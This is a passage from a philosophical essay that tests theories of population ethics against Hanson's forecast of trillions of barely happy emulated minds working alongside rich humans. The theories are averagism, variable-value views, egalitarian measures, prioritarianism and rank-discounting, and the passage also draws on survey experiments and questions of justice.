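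The background's average welfare matters as much as its size:

| Past lives | Average without ems | Average with ems | Better world for an averagist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 50 | 1.06 | Human-only |
| 100 billion humans at 10 | 13.6 | 1.15 | Human-only |
| 10 trillion lives at 5 | 5.04 | 3.03 | Human-only |
| 10 trillion lives at 0 | 0.05 | 0.53 | Mixed |
| 10 trillion lives at −5 | −4.95 | −1.97 | Mixed |

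If the background population is large enough, the averagist's ranking changes when past lives average about 1.01, the same threshold as for a critical-level theorist. The averagist must therefore know whether the average past animal lived better or worse than an em. Nobody knows this, and a slightly different view of the lives of fish would reverse the ranking.

Real background populations are probably far larger than 10 trillion. Tarsney and Thomas point out that at any one time in its recent history, the Earth has had billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. If just a trillion vertebrates were born each year, a million years would produce 10¹⁸ of them.

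An averagist might reply that an animal should count for less than a person in the average. But to keep 10¹⁸ animals at welfare 0 from reversing the ranking, each would have to count for less than one two-millionth of a human, which is almost the same as leaving them out. An averagist might instead average only over present and future lives. Tarsney and Thomas say that such versions of averagism challenge their argument. One problem with these versions is that the ranking of the same two complete histories can reverse as people die and drop out of the average.

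### Why averagism has few defenders

Many philosophers think that the welfare of long-dead people and animals should have no bearing on whether it is good to create someone now. Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children. If the ancient Egyptians lived very well, averagism makes it more likely that having a child today is bad. The same problem arises with people far away. If another galaxy contained quadrillions of people at 80, an averagist would have to say that every human born at 60 makes the universe worse, even if the two civilizations never met. Averagism therefore violates existence independence, the requirement that Blackorby and his colleagues illustrated with the settlers.

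A more serious objection to averagism is that adding miserable people can raise the average. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, give the example of a world of ten extremely unhappy people. An averagist would say that adding an eleventh, slightly less unhappy person improves this world, even though nobody benefits and one more person suffers.

Suppose that the 10 trillion past lives had a welfare level of −5 and that the 10 trillion ems live at −2, so that neither group's lives are worth living. An averagist would still welcome the ems, because they would raise the average from −4.95 to −3.47.

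Averagism also leads to Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion when the background is left out. Suppose there are 10 billion humans at 50. Adding 10 trillion ems at 1 lowers the average to about 1.05, whereas adding 4 billion people in agony at −100 lowers it only to 7.1. An averagist who had to choose would have to create the 4 billion people in agony. This is a serious problem for someone attracted to averagism because the ems' lives seem so poor.

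### What counts as one person

The average also depends on what counts as one life, so an averagist needs a reason to count the ems as 10 trillion whole lives rather than as a far larger number of short-lived copies.

If each em's life is split into a hundred separate people at 0.01, the mixed world contains about a thousand trillion people and its average drops from 1.06 to 0.0106. The human-only world already had the higher average, so the ranking stays the same. But suppose the ems live as well as the rich humans, at 60. If each em's life counts as one person, the mixed world's average is 60 and an averagist prefers it. If each em's life is split into a hundred people at 0.6, the average falls to about 0.6 and an averagist prefers the human-only world, even though nobody's experiences have changed.

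Very short lives lower average lifetime welfare even when they are pleasant. An 80-year life contains about 700,000 hours, so if its lifetime welfare is 50, an average hour contributes roughly 0.00007. If an em copy exists for only an hour and enjoys it as much as such a human would, it lowers the average almost as much as someone with welfare 0.

Averagists could avoid this by treating all the copies of one human as a single person. Hanson's thousand or so families of copies would then count as about 1,000 people. If each person's welfare is the sum of their copies' welfare, each has a welfare of 10 billion, and the average in the mixed world is about 1,060, more than 20 times the average in the human-only world. These 1,000 people raise the average as Nozick's utility monsters would.

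The averagist prefers the mixed world even if each em family counts as one person at welfare 1, rather than at 10 billion for its ten billion branches. A thousand extra people hardly affect an average over 10 billion humans, so it stays at almost exactly 60. If welfare is summed across branches, the averagist prefers the mixed world as long as there are fewer than about 202 billion separate em persons, so that each person includes more than about 50 of the 10 trillion lives on average.

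Hanson describes short-lived copies as parts of oneself that one chooses not to remember. This suggests that an em and the copies it sends off for an hour are one person. It gives less support to treating a million copies with separate homes and careers as one person, particularly if they try hard to be different from one another.

Averaging over subjective years instead of lives removes the need to decide who is the same person as whom. Splitting a life into a hundred copies, or joining a million lives into one family, doesn't change total welfare or total years. If everyone lives for 80 subjective years, the human-only world averages 0.625 points per year and the mixed world about 0.013, so an averagist using this measure would prefer the human-only world.

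The length of the ems' lives then matters a great deal. A rich human with a lifetime welfare of 60 who lives for 80 years has 0.75 points per year. An em that lived for a year and four months at the same quality would have a lifetime welfare of 1. If all the ems were like this, the mixed world would average 0.75 points per year, against 0.625 in the human-only world. An averagist who counts years would prefer the mixed world, while one who counts lives would still prefer the human-only world, by 50 to 1.06.

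| What the averagist counts | Human-only world | Mixed world | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lives | 50 | 1.06 | Human-only |
| Copies, a hundred to each life | 50 | 0.0106 | Human-only |
| 1,000 families with summed welfare | 50 | 1,060 | Mixed |
| Subjective years, if ems live for 80 years | 0.625 | 0.013 | Human-only |
| Subjective years, if ems live for 16 months | 0.625 | 0.75 | Mixed |

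Counting by subjective year, however, implies that doubling everyone's lifespan at the same quality would be no improvement, even if their lives were wonderful. Most people would disagree. Counting by life avoids this implication because a longer life at the same quality has higher lifetime welfare, but it brings back the problem of saying where one em's life ends and another's begins.

### Letting extra lives count for less and less

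Some philosophers think it is good for more people to live well, but that additional people matter less when there are already a great many. Thomas Hurka introduced such "variable value" views in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one in 1989 under the name Theory X′. In the simplest version, as Tarsney and Thomas set it out, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a factor that depends on its size. The factor always rises with the number of people, but by less and less, and never exceeds some limit. The view therefore resembles totalism for small populations and averagism for very large ones, where the factor has almost stopped rising. A more general version also transforms the average before multiplying.

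Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is n / (n + K), where n is the number of people and K is the population at which the factor reaches half its limit. Average welfare times n is just total welfare, so the value of a population is

total welfare / (n + K)

This is exactly what an averagist would get by adding K background lives at welfare 0, so the break-even value of K is again 485 billion. If K is 100 billion, the human-only world is better, with a value of 4.5 against 1.05 for the mixed world. If K is a trillion, the mixed world is better, with 0.96 against 0.50. The compromise between totalism and averagism therefore doesn't rank the two worlds until we decide how quickly extra lives lose their value, and it is hard to think of evidence that would favor a K of 100 billion over a trillion.

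Variable-value views avoid the repugnant conclusion. In this formula, a population at welfare 1 cannot have a value above 1, however large it is, and the human-only world has a value above 1 whenever K is less than 490 billion. With a larger K, enough lives at welfare 1 would be better than the human-only world, but at some lower level, such as 0.1, no number of lives would be enough.

They still imply the Sadistic Conclusion. If K is 100 billion, adding 3 billion people in agony at welfare −100 to the humans at 50 gives a value of about 1.8, while adding 10 trillion ems at 1 gives 1.04. The theorist would therefore have to prefer adding the people in agony to adding the ems.

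Past lives also matter to variable-value views. Tarsney and Thomas prove that these views converge to a critical-level view as the background population grows, with the critical level at the background's average welfare. They can't say how large the background must be for variable-value views in general, because the value of extra lives may decline arbitrarily slowly. But they show that if totalists and averagists both prefer one population to another, everyone who holds the simpler version of the variable-value view must prefer it too. With 10 trillion past lives at welfare 0, totalists and averagists both prefer the mixed world, so people who hold the simpler version also prefer it, however quickly they think extra lives lose value.

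### What people choose in experiments

Averagists and totalists accuse each other of reaching conclusions that hardly anyone could believe. Caviola and colleagues ran nine online experiments, with 5,776 American participants in all, to test what people believe. The questions used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable).

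When two populations have the same total happiness, people tend to prefer the one with the higher average. In an experiment with 825 participants, some compared 4,000 people at a happiness level of +60 with 6,000 people at +40. They answered this and two similar questions about millions or billions of people on a scale from 1 (the smaller, happier population) to 7 (the larger one), and the average answer was 2.28. Only about a third of these participants worked out the totals correctly, but leaving out those who made mistakes did not change the pattern.

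When average happiness is the same, people also care about a civilization's size, and they prefer larger ones up to a point. Some of 789 participants compared pairs of equally happy civilizations, one ten times the size of the other. A strict averagist would be indifferent and answer 4, while higher answers favored the larger civilization. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (mean 5.12) and slightly preferred 10 million to 1 million (4.33). But they preferred 1 billion to 10 billion (3.71), even though the researchers had told them there would be no overcrowding. The median participant thought the ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million. Many of these people might find 10 trillion ems too many, however well the ems lived.

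A third experiment, with 461 participants, tested the tradeoff between population size and average directly. Participants compared a civilization of 1,000 people at 100 with a larger one at a lower level. They preferred 100,000 people at 90 to the 1,000, were about evenly divided when the larger group lived at 70, and preferred the 1,000 when it lived at 50. On average, they still preferred the 1,000 when the group at 50 grew from 100,000 to a billion. Caviola and colleagues infer that people would also prefer the smaller group to an enormous population at 1, an extrapolation that the direction of the answers makes plausible.

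The closest test of mere addition had 482 participants. Those asked about happy populations compared a civilization of 1,000 people at level 100 with one containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at a lower level. The researchers told them that the two groups lived too far apart ever to meet, like the groups on either side of Parfit's ocean. They asked some participants to answer from their gut and others to think carefully. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller civilization is much better) to 7 (the larger one is much better).

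| Welfare of the additional people | Gut reaction | Careful reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |

When the extra people lived at 10, participants tended to think that the world was better without them. Parfit expected that most people could not honestly say this, but he asked whether it would have been better if the extra group had never existed, while these participants compared two civilizations. When the researchers asked a question more like Parfit's, whether it is good or bad for happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the current average, the mean answer was 4.85, on the side of good. In the happy condition, 27% of participants gave an averagist answer when comparing civilizations and a totalist answer to the general question.

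The participants' answers about suffering make the averagist responses less persuasive. Other participants in the same experiment compared 1,000 people at −100 with a civilization of those people plus 1,000 more at a slightly less terrible level. They tended to prefer the larger civilization, even when the additional people lived at −90. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good for such people to come into existence, participants said it was bad. People who focus on the average seem not to notice that this can favor adding people who suffer until someone points it out, and they may be making a similar oversight when they decide that the ems would make the human-only world worse.

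The economist Dean Spears found less support for averagism. His *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017) reports that increasing an option's population made participants more likely to choose it. According to Caviola and colleagues, he also asked people to rank populations of 10 billion or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. The larger population was rated better by 46% when everyone had an excellent life, but by only 35% when the lives were good. Only 12% were indifferent to size, as a strict averagist would be. The vagueness of "many more" and worries about overpopulation may have influenced the answers.

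In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) described a happy couple with two children who were deciding whether to have a third, and asked participants which facts were moral reasons for or against. In two studies, with 232 and 186 participants, about 74% and 75% said that both the prospect of a very good life and the prospect of a very bad one were relevant. Only 12.5% and 15% counted the bad life but not the good one. Spears then told 426 other participants how good the child's life would be, using a randomly chosen level for each participant on a ladder from 0 to 10. Each extra step made people about 5 percentage points more likely to call the child's quality of life a reason in favor.

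A further study with 264 participants tested a case closer to mere addition. Spears told half of them that the parents, their other children and everyone else would be just as well off whether or not the couple had the baby. This made no difference to the answers. Most of these participants would presumably think that if an extra life would be good, that is a reason to create it, but the studies provide little evidence about their views on averages, since nobody had to choose between one more good life and a higher average.

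Spears also found weak evidence (p = 0.077) that people who think more carefully give more weight to how good a child's life would be. Some participants first took a short test of trick arithmetic problems, which tends to make people more reflective, and the quality of the child's life affected their answers slightly more. Spears uses this to support the psychologist Joshua Greene's suggestion that we should trust gut reactions less on problems that neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has prepared us for. If Greene is right, this applies even more to trillions of copied minds than to an extra child. But reflection had a limited effect on Caviola and colleagues' participants, and those who thought carefully still preferred, on average, to leave out the additional people at 10.

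These experiments asked about human beings, not ems, and some participants might give software less weight than people, or none. In the mere addition test, the added people lived at 10 or above and equaled the original group in number, whereas the ems live at 1 and outnumber the humans by a thousand to one. Both differences would probably lead to more averagist answers. But the original 1,000 people gained nothing from the newcomers, and participants might have accepted the extra lives more readily if the original people had benefited.

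## How much does the inequality count against the mixed world?

The participants in Caviola and colleagues' study who preferred not to add worse-off newcomers may have disliked lowering the average or making an equal civilization unequal. An egalitarian can ignore the average and still object to the mixed world, because 10 trillion people there are 59 points worse off than the other 10 billion.

Parfit (1997) uses the name "telic egalitarians" for people who think it is in itself bad, apart from effects such as envy or crime, if some are worse off than others. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, adds the condition that people are worse off through no fault or choice of their own, which he thinks is bad because it is unfair. He regards the concern for equality as one part of our concern for fairness. For example, if he gives Andrea one piece of candy and Rebecca two, Andrea will immediately call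 it unfair. So he has no objection when parents freely make sacrifices that leave their children better off than they are.

An em did not choose its position, even though it remembers agreeing to be copied. The original made that choice, and the copy could not have had a human's life at 60, because its only alternative was not to exist. The ems therefore meet Temkin's condition, and the remaining question is how bad the inequality is.

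### The Gini coefficient

Trammell and Patel used the Gini coefficient to describe incomes, but it can also describe inequality in welfare. It is then the average welfare gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average welfare.

Suppose there are r ems for every human. A person picked at random is human with probability 1/(1 + r) and an em with probability r/(1 + r). The two people differ only if one is a human and the other an em, which has a probability of 2r/(1 + r)², and they then differ by 59. The average gap is therefore 118r/(1 + r)². Average welfare is (60 + r)/(1 + r), so the Gini coefficient is

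G = 59r / [(1 + r)(60 + r)]

| Ems per human | Average gap between two random people | Gini coefficient | Gap between an em and a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 0.48 | 59 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.77 | 59 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 59 |

The Gini peaks at about 8 ems per human and then falls, even though the welfare gap between ems and humans does not shrink. With 10 ems per human, the humans are 9% of the population and have 86% of the welfare. With 1,000 ems per human, they are 0.1% of the population and have less than 6% of the welfare, and two people picked at random are almost always both ems. Welfare in that world has a far lower Gini than American incomes do today (0.42).

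The low figure depends on two assumptions about the ems. The first is that they have a welfare level of 1 rather than something closer to zero. The Gini measures gaps relative to the average, so it would be 0.37 if the ems lived at 0.1, and 0.999 if they lived at 0, because the humans would then have all the welfare. A forecaster who cannot tell a life at 0 from a life at 1 therefore cannot say whether the mixed world is almost perfectly equal or almost perfectly unequal.

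The other assumption is that all the ems live equally well. Hanson expects their wages to be more equal than ours but their speeds and lifespans to be much less equal, and he thinks ems who live indefinitely may accumulate very unequal wealth. If half the ems lived at 0 and half at 2, the average would not change, but the Gini would rise from 0.06 to 0.53. A difference of 2 points among the ems would affect the Gini far more than the difference of 59 points between ems and humans, because so few pairs include a human.

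### Complaints

Temkin himself judges inequality by the complaints of the people who are worse off. As Arrhenius (2013) describes the theory in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, a person has a complaint, voiced or not, against everyone who is better off, and we add up all the complaints. Each em then has a complaint of 59 against each of 10 billion humans. The total is 5.9 × 10²⁴, and every additional em raises it by 590 billion. In a simpler version, each em complains only about its distance from the best-off, and the total is 590 trillion.

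The two approaches disagree whenever the population grows. If we double the number of humans and the number of ems, the Gini and all the other standard economic measures of inequality stay the same, but the number of pairs with a complaint quadruples. Arrhenius thinks that doubling a population can make its inequality worse, because more badly-off people then have something to complain about.

But adding up complaints leads to what Temkin calls the Repellant Conclusion. However extreme the gaps in one world, the inequality in a large enough world with tiny gaps is worse. Suppose 77 trillion people live at 100 and another 77 trillion at 100.001. There are so many pairs of worse-off and better-off people that their complaints add up to slightly more than those of the ems. Yet the worse-off half could hardly notice the difference, and they live 99 points better than an em. Temkin regards this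 as a serious objection to his own theory.

### Valuing equality as well as minding inequality

Arrhenius looks for a measure between these two. He starts with one person at 10 and one at 20, then adds 998 more people at 20. The Gini falls from about 0.17 to about 0.0005, while the sum of the gaps rises from 10 to 9,990. He thinks the larger population is better from an egalitarian point of view, because 498,501 pairs of people are now equals and only 999 are not. But the Gini also falls, to about 0.13, if he adds just one person at 20. He thinks it should not fall in this case, because the worst-off person now has two complaints instead of one, and the addition creates only one pair of equals.

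He therefore proposes a view he calls positive egalitarianism, on which each unequal pair is bad and each equal pair is good. In *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered*, Arrhenius and Mosquera call the usual view, on which only the unequal pairs matter, negative egalitarianism.

The mixed world has about 10²³ pairs of a human and an em, and about 5 × 10²⁵ pairs of ems. The pairs of humans are in both worlds and cancel out. A positive egalitarian who adds up the value of all pairs would therefore rank the mixed world above the human-only world on equality alone, unless a pair 59 points apart is more than 500 times as bad as an equal pair is good. This ranking doesn't require the ems to be exactly equal. Arrhenius suggests that a pair at 9 and 10 might have some positive value too.

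The result depends on how the value of equal pairs adds up, which Arrhenius leaves open. He mentions that this value might have an upper limit. If it does, adding ems would soon stop increasing the value of their equality with one another, while their complaints against the humans would keep growing, and the human-only world would eventually be better. He also suggests that an equal relation may be worth less at some welfare levels than at others.

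*Why we should be negative about positive egalitarianism* argues that neither change saves the theory, because positive egalitarians must still prefer a huge, perfectly equal population at a low positive level to a smaller, perfectly equal one with very satisfying lives. A world containing only the 10 trillion ems would then be better in terms of equality than the human-only world, although nobody is worse off than anybody else in either. Arrhenius accepts that size matters in this way. He says the larger population is no *more equal*, but contains more of what egalitarians should care about. People who care about equality only because they find inequality unfair have no reason to accept this, since neither world contains any unfairness.

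### Weighing inequality against total welfare

An egalitarian who also cares about total welfare could, for example, multiply the total by 1 − G, so that a perfectly equal world keeps its whole total. This reduces the mixed world's 10.6 trillion points to about 10 trillion and leaves the human-only world's 500 billion unchanged, so the mixed world is still about 20 times better by this measure.

Another option is to multiply the ems' gaps by some weight and subtract the result from total welfare. The mixed world has 10.1 trillion more points of welfare than the human-only world, and the ems' gaps add up to 590 trillion, so a weight above about 0.017 makes the human-only world better. Each em adds 1 point of welfare and a gap of 59, so at any weight above 1/59, each additional em makes the world worse.

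The two methods also disagree about smaller numbers of ems. The table shows the value of each world, divided by the number of humans, with the gaps weighted at 0.02.

| Ems per human | Total welfare | Total multiplied by 1 − G | Total minus 0.02 × the ems' gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 61 | 31.5 | 59.8 |
| 10 | 70 | 16.4 | 58.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 101.6 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,001 | −120 |

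If we measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, adding 10 ems per human makes the world much worse than having none, but adding more than about 48 per human makes it better. It is hard to see why an egalitarian would object to 100 billion ems and welcome 10 trillion, when each em is just as far below the humans in both cases. If we subtract the gaps instead, a few ems are acceptable because the humans gain, but more than about 56 per human are not. This matches the usual objection to the forecast better, but it requires a weight for the gaps, and the idea of unfairness doesn't determine whether that weight should be 0.01 or 0.02.

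If each em has a complaint against every human, not just against the best-off level, the weight needed to reject the mixed world is far smaller, less than two trillionths. Doubling the population of both worlds doubles total welfare but quadruples the number of complaints, so any weight above zero is enough once the populations are large enough. A weight that seems reasonable for a village could therefore make equality outweigh every other consideration in a population of trillions.

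### Levelling down

If every human in the mixed world fell from 60 to 1 and no em gained anything, the inequality would disappear. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the world would then be better in one respect, although 10 billion people would be much worse off and nobody better off. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Huemer (2012) points out that the change would be good in the same respect even if it left everyone below where the worse-off group started, for example with all the humans and ems at ½.

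Most egalitarians reply that levelling down would be worse overall. Parfit (2012) discusses Moderate Egalitarians, who hold that a change that is worse for some people and better for nobody is always worse, all things considered. He does not think this answers the levelling down objection, because we should not judge a moral theory only by its overall verdicts. Arrhenius is not persuaded by the objection, but he says it would be different if a theory implied that levelling down was better all things considered.

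Subtracting gaps implies this if the weight on gaps is large enough to make the human-only world the better one. Taking one point from every human lowers total welfare by 10 billion and reduces the ems' gaps by 10 trillion, which is an improvement overall at any weight above 0.001. The weight needed to make the human-only world the better one is 0.017, which is 17 times as large. So an egalitarian who rejects the mixed world on these grounds must also think it would be better, all things considered, to ruin the lives of 10 billion humans when nobody would benefit.

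Other ways of measuring inequality face the same difficulty. Suppose an egalitarian accepts that levelling down makes the world worse overall. The mixed world is then better than a world in which all 10.01 trillion people live at 1. That world and the human-only world are both perfectly equal. If the egalitarian ranks equal worlds by total welfare, the world at 1 is better, because it has 10.01 trillion points and the human-only world has 500 billion. The mixed world must therefore be better than the human-only world, however we measure inequality and however much it matters.

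An egalitarian can reject this argument by refusing to rank equal worlds by total welfare. Many people will want to, because that ranking puts 10 trillion lives at 1 above 10 billion at 50. But their objection is then to the repugnant conclusion. They would object to a world containing only the ems for the same reason, so the objection has little to do with the gap between humans and ems.

### Inequality that comes from adding people

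The argument also assumes that "better than" is transitive, which Temkin came to doubt because of the mere addition paradox.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wrote that inequality that comes about through mere addition does not make the outcome worse. But he also called the inequality in A+ a bad feature. Dancy, in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, notes that this remark seems to conflict with Temkin's report that Parfit does not find such inequality objectionable, and asks how the two fit together. Perhaps the inequality is regrettable in the sense that it would be better if the worse-off group lived as well as the others, but not in the sense that it would be better if they had never lived, since they don't exist in A and so are no better off there.

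On this view, the badness of an inequality depends on what we compare it with. The inequality counts against the mixed world when we compare it with an equal world, where the same people all live at the mixed world's average of 1.06, because the ems could have done better. It doesn't count when we compare the mixed world with the human-only world, because no em could have been better off there. Someone could then hold that the mixed world is no worse than the human-only world, the equal world is better than the mixed world, and the human-only world is better than the equal world. *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987) concludes that, on Parfit's assumptions, "better than" may not be transitive.

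Even if Parfit is right about mere addition, he exempts only part of the inequality between humans and ems. In the strict version, the ems live at 1 and the humans at 50, and the gap of 49 comes from adding the ems. In the main version, the humans gain another 10 points from the ems' work. Someone could count only those 10 points, because the humans owe them to the ems. The ems' gaps would then add up to 100 trillion, and the weight needed to reject the mixed world would rise from 0.017 to about 0.1. Whether the humans may justly keep that gain is a separate question from how much the gap matters.

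Rendall argues that inequality from mere addition makes the world worse, but not because it is bad in itself. He imagines a world, J, that contains only Robinson, who has a good life. In J+, Robinson is just as well off, and a million other people work ten hours a day in a cold sweatshop, with lives barely worth living. In K, Robinson works in the sweatshop too, which makes it possible to give everyone heating, padded chairs and a radio. Rendall thinks J is better than K, because no number of mediocre lives is as good as one good life. He also thinks K is better than J+, because a million people gain and only one loses. J+ must then be worse than J. He blames the inequality in J+, because it makes moving to K an improvement even though K is worse than J.

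The ems are much like the sweatshop workers, so the same reasoning would rank the mixed world below the human-only world, even though the humans gain. But this reasoning depends on the claim that good lives outrank any number of mediocre ones, which a totalist denies. Rendall also has to explain why a person with a good life may refuse to trade it for any length of time in the sweatshop, while Robinson may not refuse to give up his good life once the workers exist. His answer is that a person who makes the trade also gets the benefits, whereas Robinson's good life does nothing for the workers, who have no other life to live. If this is right, the inequality matters because it gives the ems a claim on the humans' wealth, and meeting that claim would leave nobody with a good life.

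### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians want to help the worst-off but don't think inequality is bad in itself. They hold that a gain in welfare counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Because they don't compare people with one another, they don't see levelling down as an improvement in any respect. A gain to the em at 1 would count just as much if no rich humans existed.

A total prioritarian ranks populations by converting each person's welfare into a value that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases, then adding up the values. If that value is the square root of welfare, a human at 50 counts for about 7.07, a human at 60 for about 7.75 and an em at 1 for 1. The human-only world is worth 70.7 billion and the mixed world about 10.08 trillion, or about 140 times as much. For a totalist, the mixed world is worth only about 21 times as much.

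Giving priority to the worst-off therefore strengthens the case for creating more of them. Taking square roots greatly reduces the value of a rich human's welfare but leaves an em's unchanged, so about 7 ems, rather than 50, match one human in the human-only world. Stronger priority increases the mixed world's advantage, and with fourth roots it is about 377 times better. In the limit of ever stronger priority, every life above zero has the same value, and the mixed world is 1,001 times better because it has 1,001 times as many people. Prioritarianism then amounts to counting the lives worth living, as Hanson's criterion does.

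Prioritarianism is easiest to apply when the same people exist whatever we choose. Someone who could give a point of welfare to a human at 60 or an em at 1 has good reason to give it to the em. But this doesn't show that it is good to create someone who will need help, and adding up the values of lives treats helping someone and creating someone alike. *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber 2014) discusses versions that avoid this by subtracting a critical level or by averaging. With square roots, a critical level just above 1 makes the human-only world better, as it did for a totalist. Averaging also favors the human-only world, by 7.07 to 1.01. In each case the priority for the worst-off makes little difference, and the result depends on how the theorist counts additional people.

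The figure of 140 also assumes that no em has a life below zero. The square root curve is infinitely steep at zero, so no extension of it below zero could give miserable people greater priority than people near zero. If the worst possible life is instead at −100 and the value of a life is √(welfare + 100) − 10, which is still zero at the neutral level, the mixed world is only about 23 times better. It then stays ahead until 0.5% of the ems, or 50 billion, live at −100, compared with 1% for a totalist. Priority for the worst-off thus gives more weight to barely happy ems, but it also means that a smaller share of terrible lives can cancel the mixed world's advantage.

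### Weights that depend on rank

Asheim and Zuber propose a theory in which the weight of a person's welfare depends on how many people are worse off than they are. Line everyone up from the worst-off to the best-off. In its simplest form, with a critical level of zero, the value of a population is

β × u₁ + β² × u₂ + … + βⁿ × uₙ

Here u₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person, uₙ is the welfare of the best-off, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Each weight is smaller than the last, so the worst-off person counts most. The theory also allows a prioritarian curve, such as the square root.

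Suppose that β is ½ and there is one human at 50, so the value of the world is 25. If we add an em at 1, the em ranks first and the human moves to second, where the weight is only ¼. The value falls to ½ + 12.5 = 13. Even if the human gains 10 points from the em's work, the value is only 15.5. So the theory rejects both mere addition and Dominance Addition. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge the conflict with mere addition and cite the familiar egalitarian objection to that principle.

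With billions of people, β has to be extremely close to 1, or else only the first few dozen people in the line would matter. It is easier to describe β by how many people it takes for the weight to halve. If the weight halves with every billion people, the 10 billion humans at 50 are worth nearly 50, on a scale where an endless population at welfare w is worth w. In the mixed world, the ems come first and use up practically all the weight, so the world is worth 1. The humans come after 10 trillion ems, so it hardly matters whether their welfare is 60 or 6,000.

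The human-only world is better if the weight halves within about 343 billion people. If it falls more slowly, more of the ems' lives count, and the mixed world is better. As β approaches 1, the theory approaches totalism (or total prioritarianism, if it uses a curve). As β approaches 0, it approaches a view on which everyone except the worst-off person matters only for breaking ties.

Asheim and Zuber show that copying a population many times has a similar effect to lowering β. If the weight halves with every million people, adding 10 million ems to 10,000 humans would be an improvement, but adding 100 million ems to 100,000 humans would make things worse, even though the proportions and welfare levels are the same. So how the theory ranks the forecast depends partly on the forecast's enormous population, not only on the difference between 60 and 1.

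The theory avoids the repugnant conclusion because the weights have a limited sum, so no number of lives at 1 can be worth more than 1 on this scale. It also handles past lives better than averagism does, because adding the same worst-off people to two populations never changes how the populations rank. It therefore doesn't matter how many animals have lived below the level of the ems. Under averagism, 10 trillion past lives at 0 were enough to make the mixed world better, but Asheim and Zuber's theory counts those lives first in both worlds, so they cancel out.

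*Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* explains that, when populations are large, a theory that treats everyone alike tends either to let the welfare of the single worst-off person decide everything or to let a great many better-off people outweigh those at the bottom. Rank-discounted theories address this by falling between the two, but for a population as large as the ems they are much closer to letting the worst-off decide.

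Like the theories that imply Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion, Asheim and Zuber's theory can still rank adding people in agony above adding ems who are glad to be alive. Suppose again that the weight halves with every billion people, and that we have to add either 10 trillion ems at 1 or 500 million people in agony at −100 to the 10 billion humans. Adding the ems gives a world worth 1, and adding the people in agony gives one worth about 6. Asheim and Zuber prove that their theory avoids a more extreme version of the conclusion, in which any population of terrible lives, however large, is better than some population of good ones.

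The theory also ranks the mixed world below the human-only world when the ems' lives are very good. If the ems lived at 49 instead of 1 and the humans still gained 10 points, the mixed world would be worth 49 and the human-only world about 49.95. Yet every human would be better off, and 10 trillion more people would have excellent lives. Herlitz thought it ludicrous to deny that a change like this is an improvement.

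## Is it unjust that humans live on income from the ems' work?

Averages, Gini coefficients and rank weights depend only on how well people live, so they give the same result whether the ems' low position comes from bad luck or from theft. Parfit's definition of mere addition also requires that the extra people's existence involve no social injustice. He wanted to know whether extra worthwhile lives make an outcome worse, and an injustice would be a separate reason for thinking so. He uses an ocean and deafness in his examples to exclude injustice, since nobody has done anything to the worse-off group.

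Humans would own much of the capital that ems work with, lend many ems the money to pay for their own creation, and collect repayment from their wages. If this arrangement is unjust, the mere addition argument may still be sound, but it would not apply to the forecast. Dominance Addition doesn't settle the matter either, because it holds only when other things are equal.

### Wrongdoing and power

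Unlike telic egalitarians, the people Parfit calls deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing. They would therefore object to the gap between 60 and 1 only if someone had wronged the ems, and a woman who inherited shares from her grandmother and has never dealt with an em has probably not wronged them. On Nozick's theory of property, people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, and lending to a willing borrower is a just way to acquire more. An egalitarian who accepts that theory has no objection to loans that ems freely take. An egalitarian who traces today's fortunes back to conquest might object, but the same objection would have applied to the owners before any em existed.

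Other egalitarians care most about power. In Philip Pettit's account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's life at will, so even a master who never gives an order dominates his slave. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the point of equality is to end such relations, not to even out luck. By this standard the rich group in A+ dominates nobody, because it cannot reach the other continent. The forecast is different because whoever owns an em's hardware would have more power over it than most landlords have over a tenant. Hanson wrote in 1994 that a copy that ran out of money would have to be "evicted" from its brain and body.

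It is less clear that humans would hold the power. Caplan insisted on Econlib that they would be "ultimately in charge", and that robots would dominate them no more than factory workers dominate shareholders. Hanson expects humans to become marginal and to rely on courts and governments that ems run. If he is right, the ems could take the humans' property whenever they chose, and the rich humans would be the dominated group on Pettit's account. The domination objection to the forecast is therefore stronger if Caplan is right than if Hanson is, although even then creditors could dominate individual ems.

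### Kavka's slave child

Could humans wrong the ems by an arrangement without which the ems would not exist? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case from Gregory Kavka (1982) that tests this. A couple sign a binding contract with a wealthy man, who pays them $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. The child suffers, but has a life worth living. Kavka calls what the couple do outrageous. But if they had refused and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment and had a different child. The contract has not made this child worse off than he would otherwise have been, so it is hard to say whom the couple have harmed.

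David Boonin accepts that the couple do nothing wrong. In ordinary life, a person who is badly off has usually been better off or could have been, and Boonin thinks we mistakenly react the same way to the couple's case, where neither is true. But many people still condemn the couple when they keep this difference in mind.

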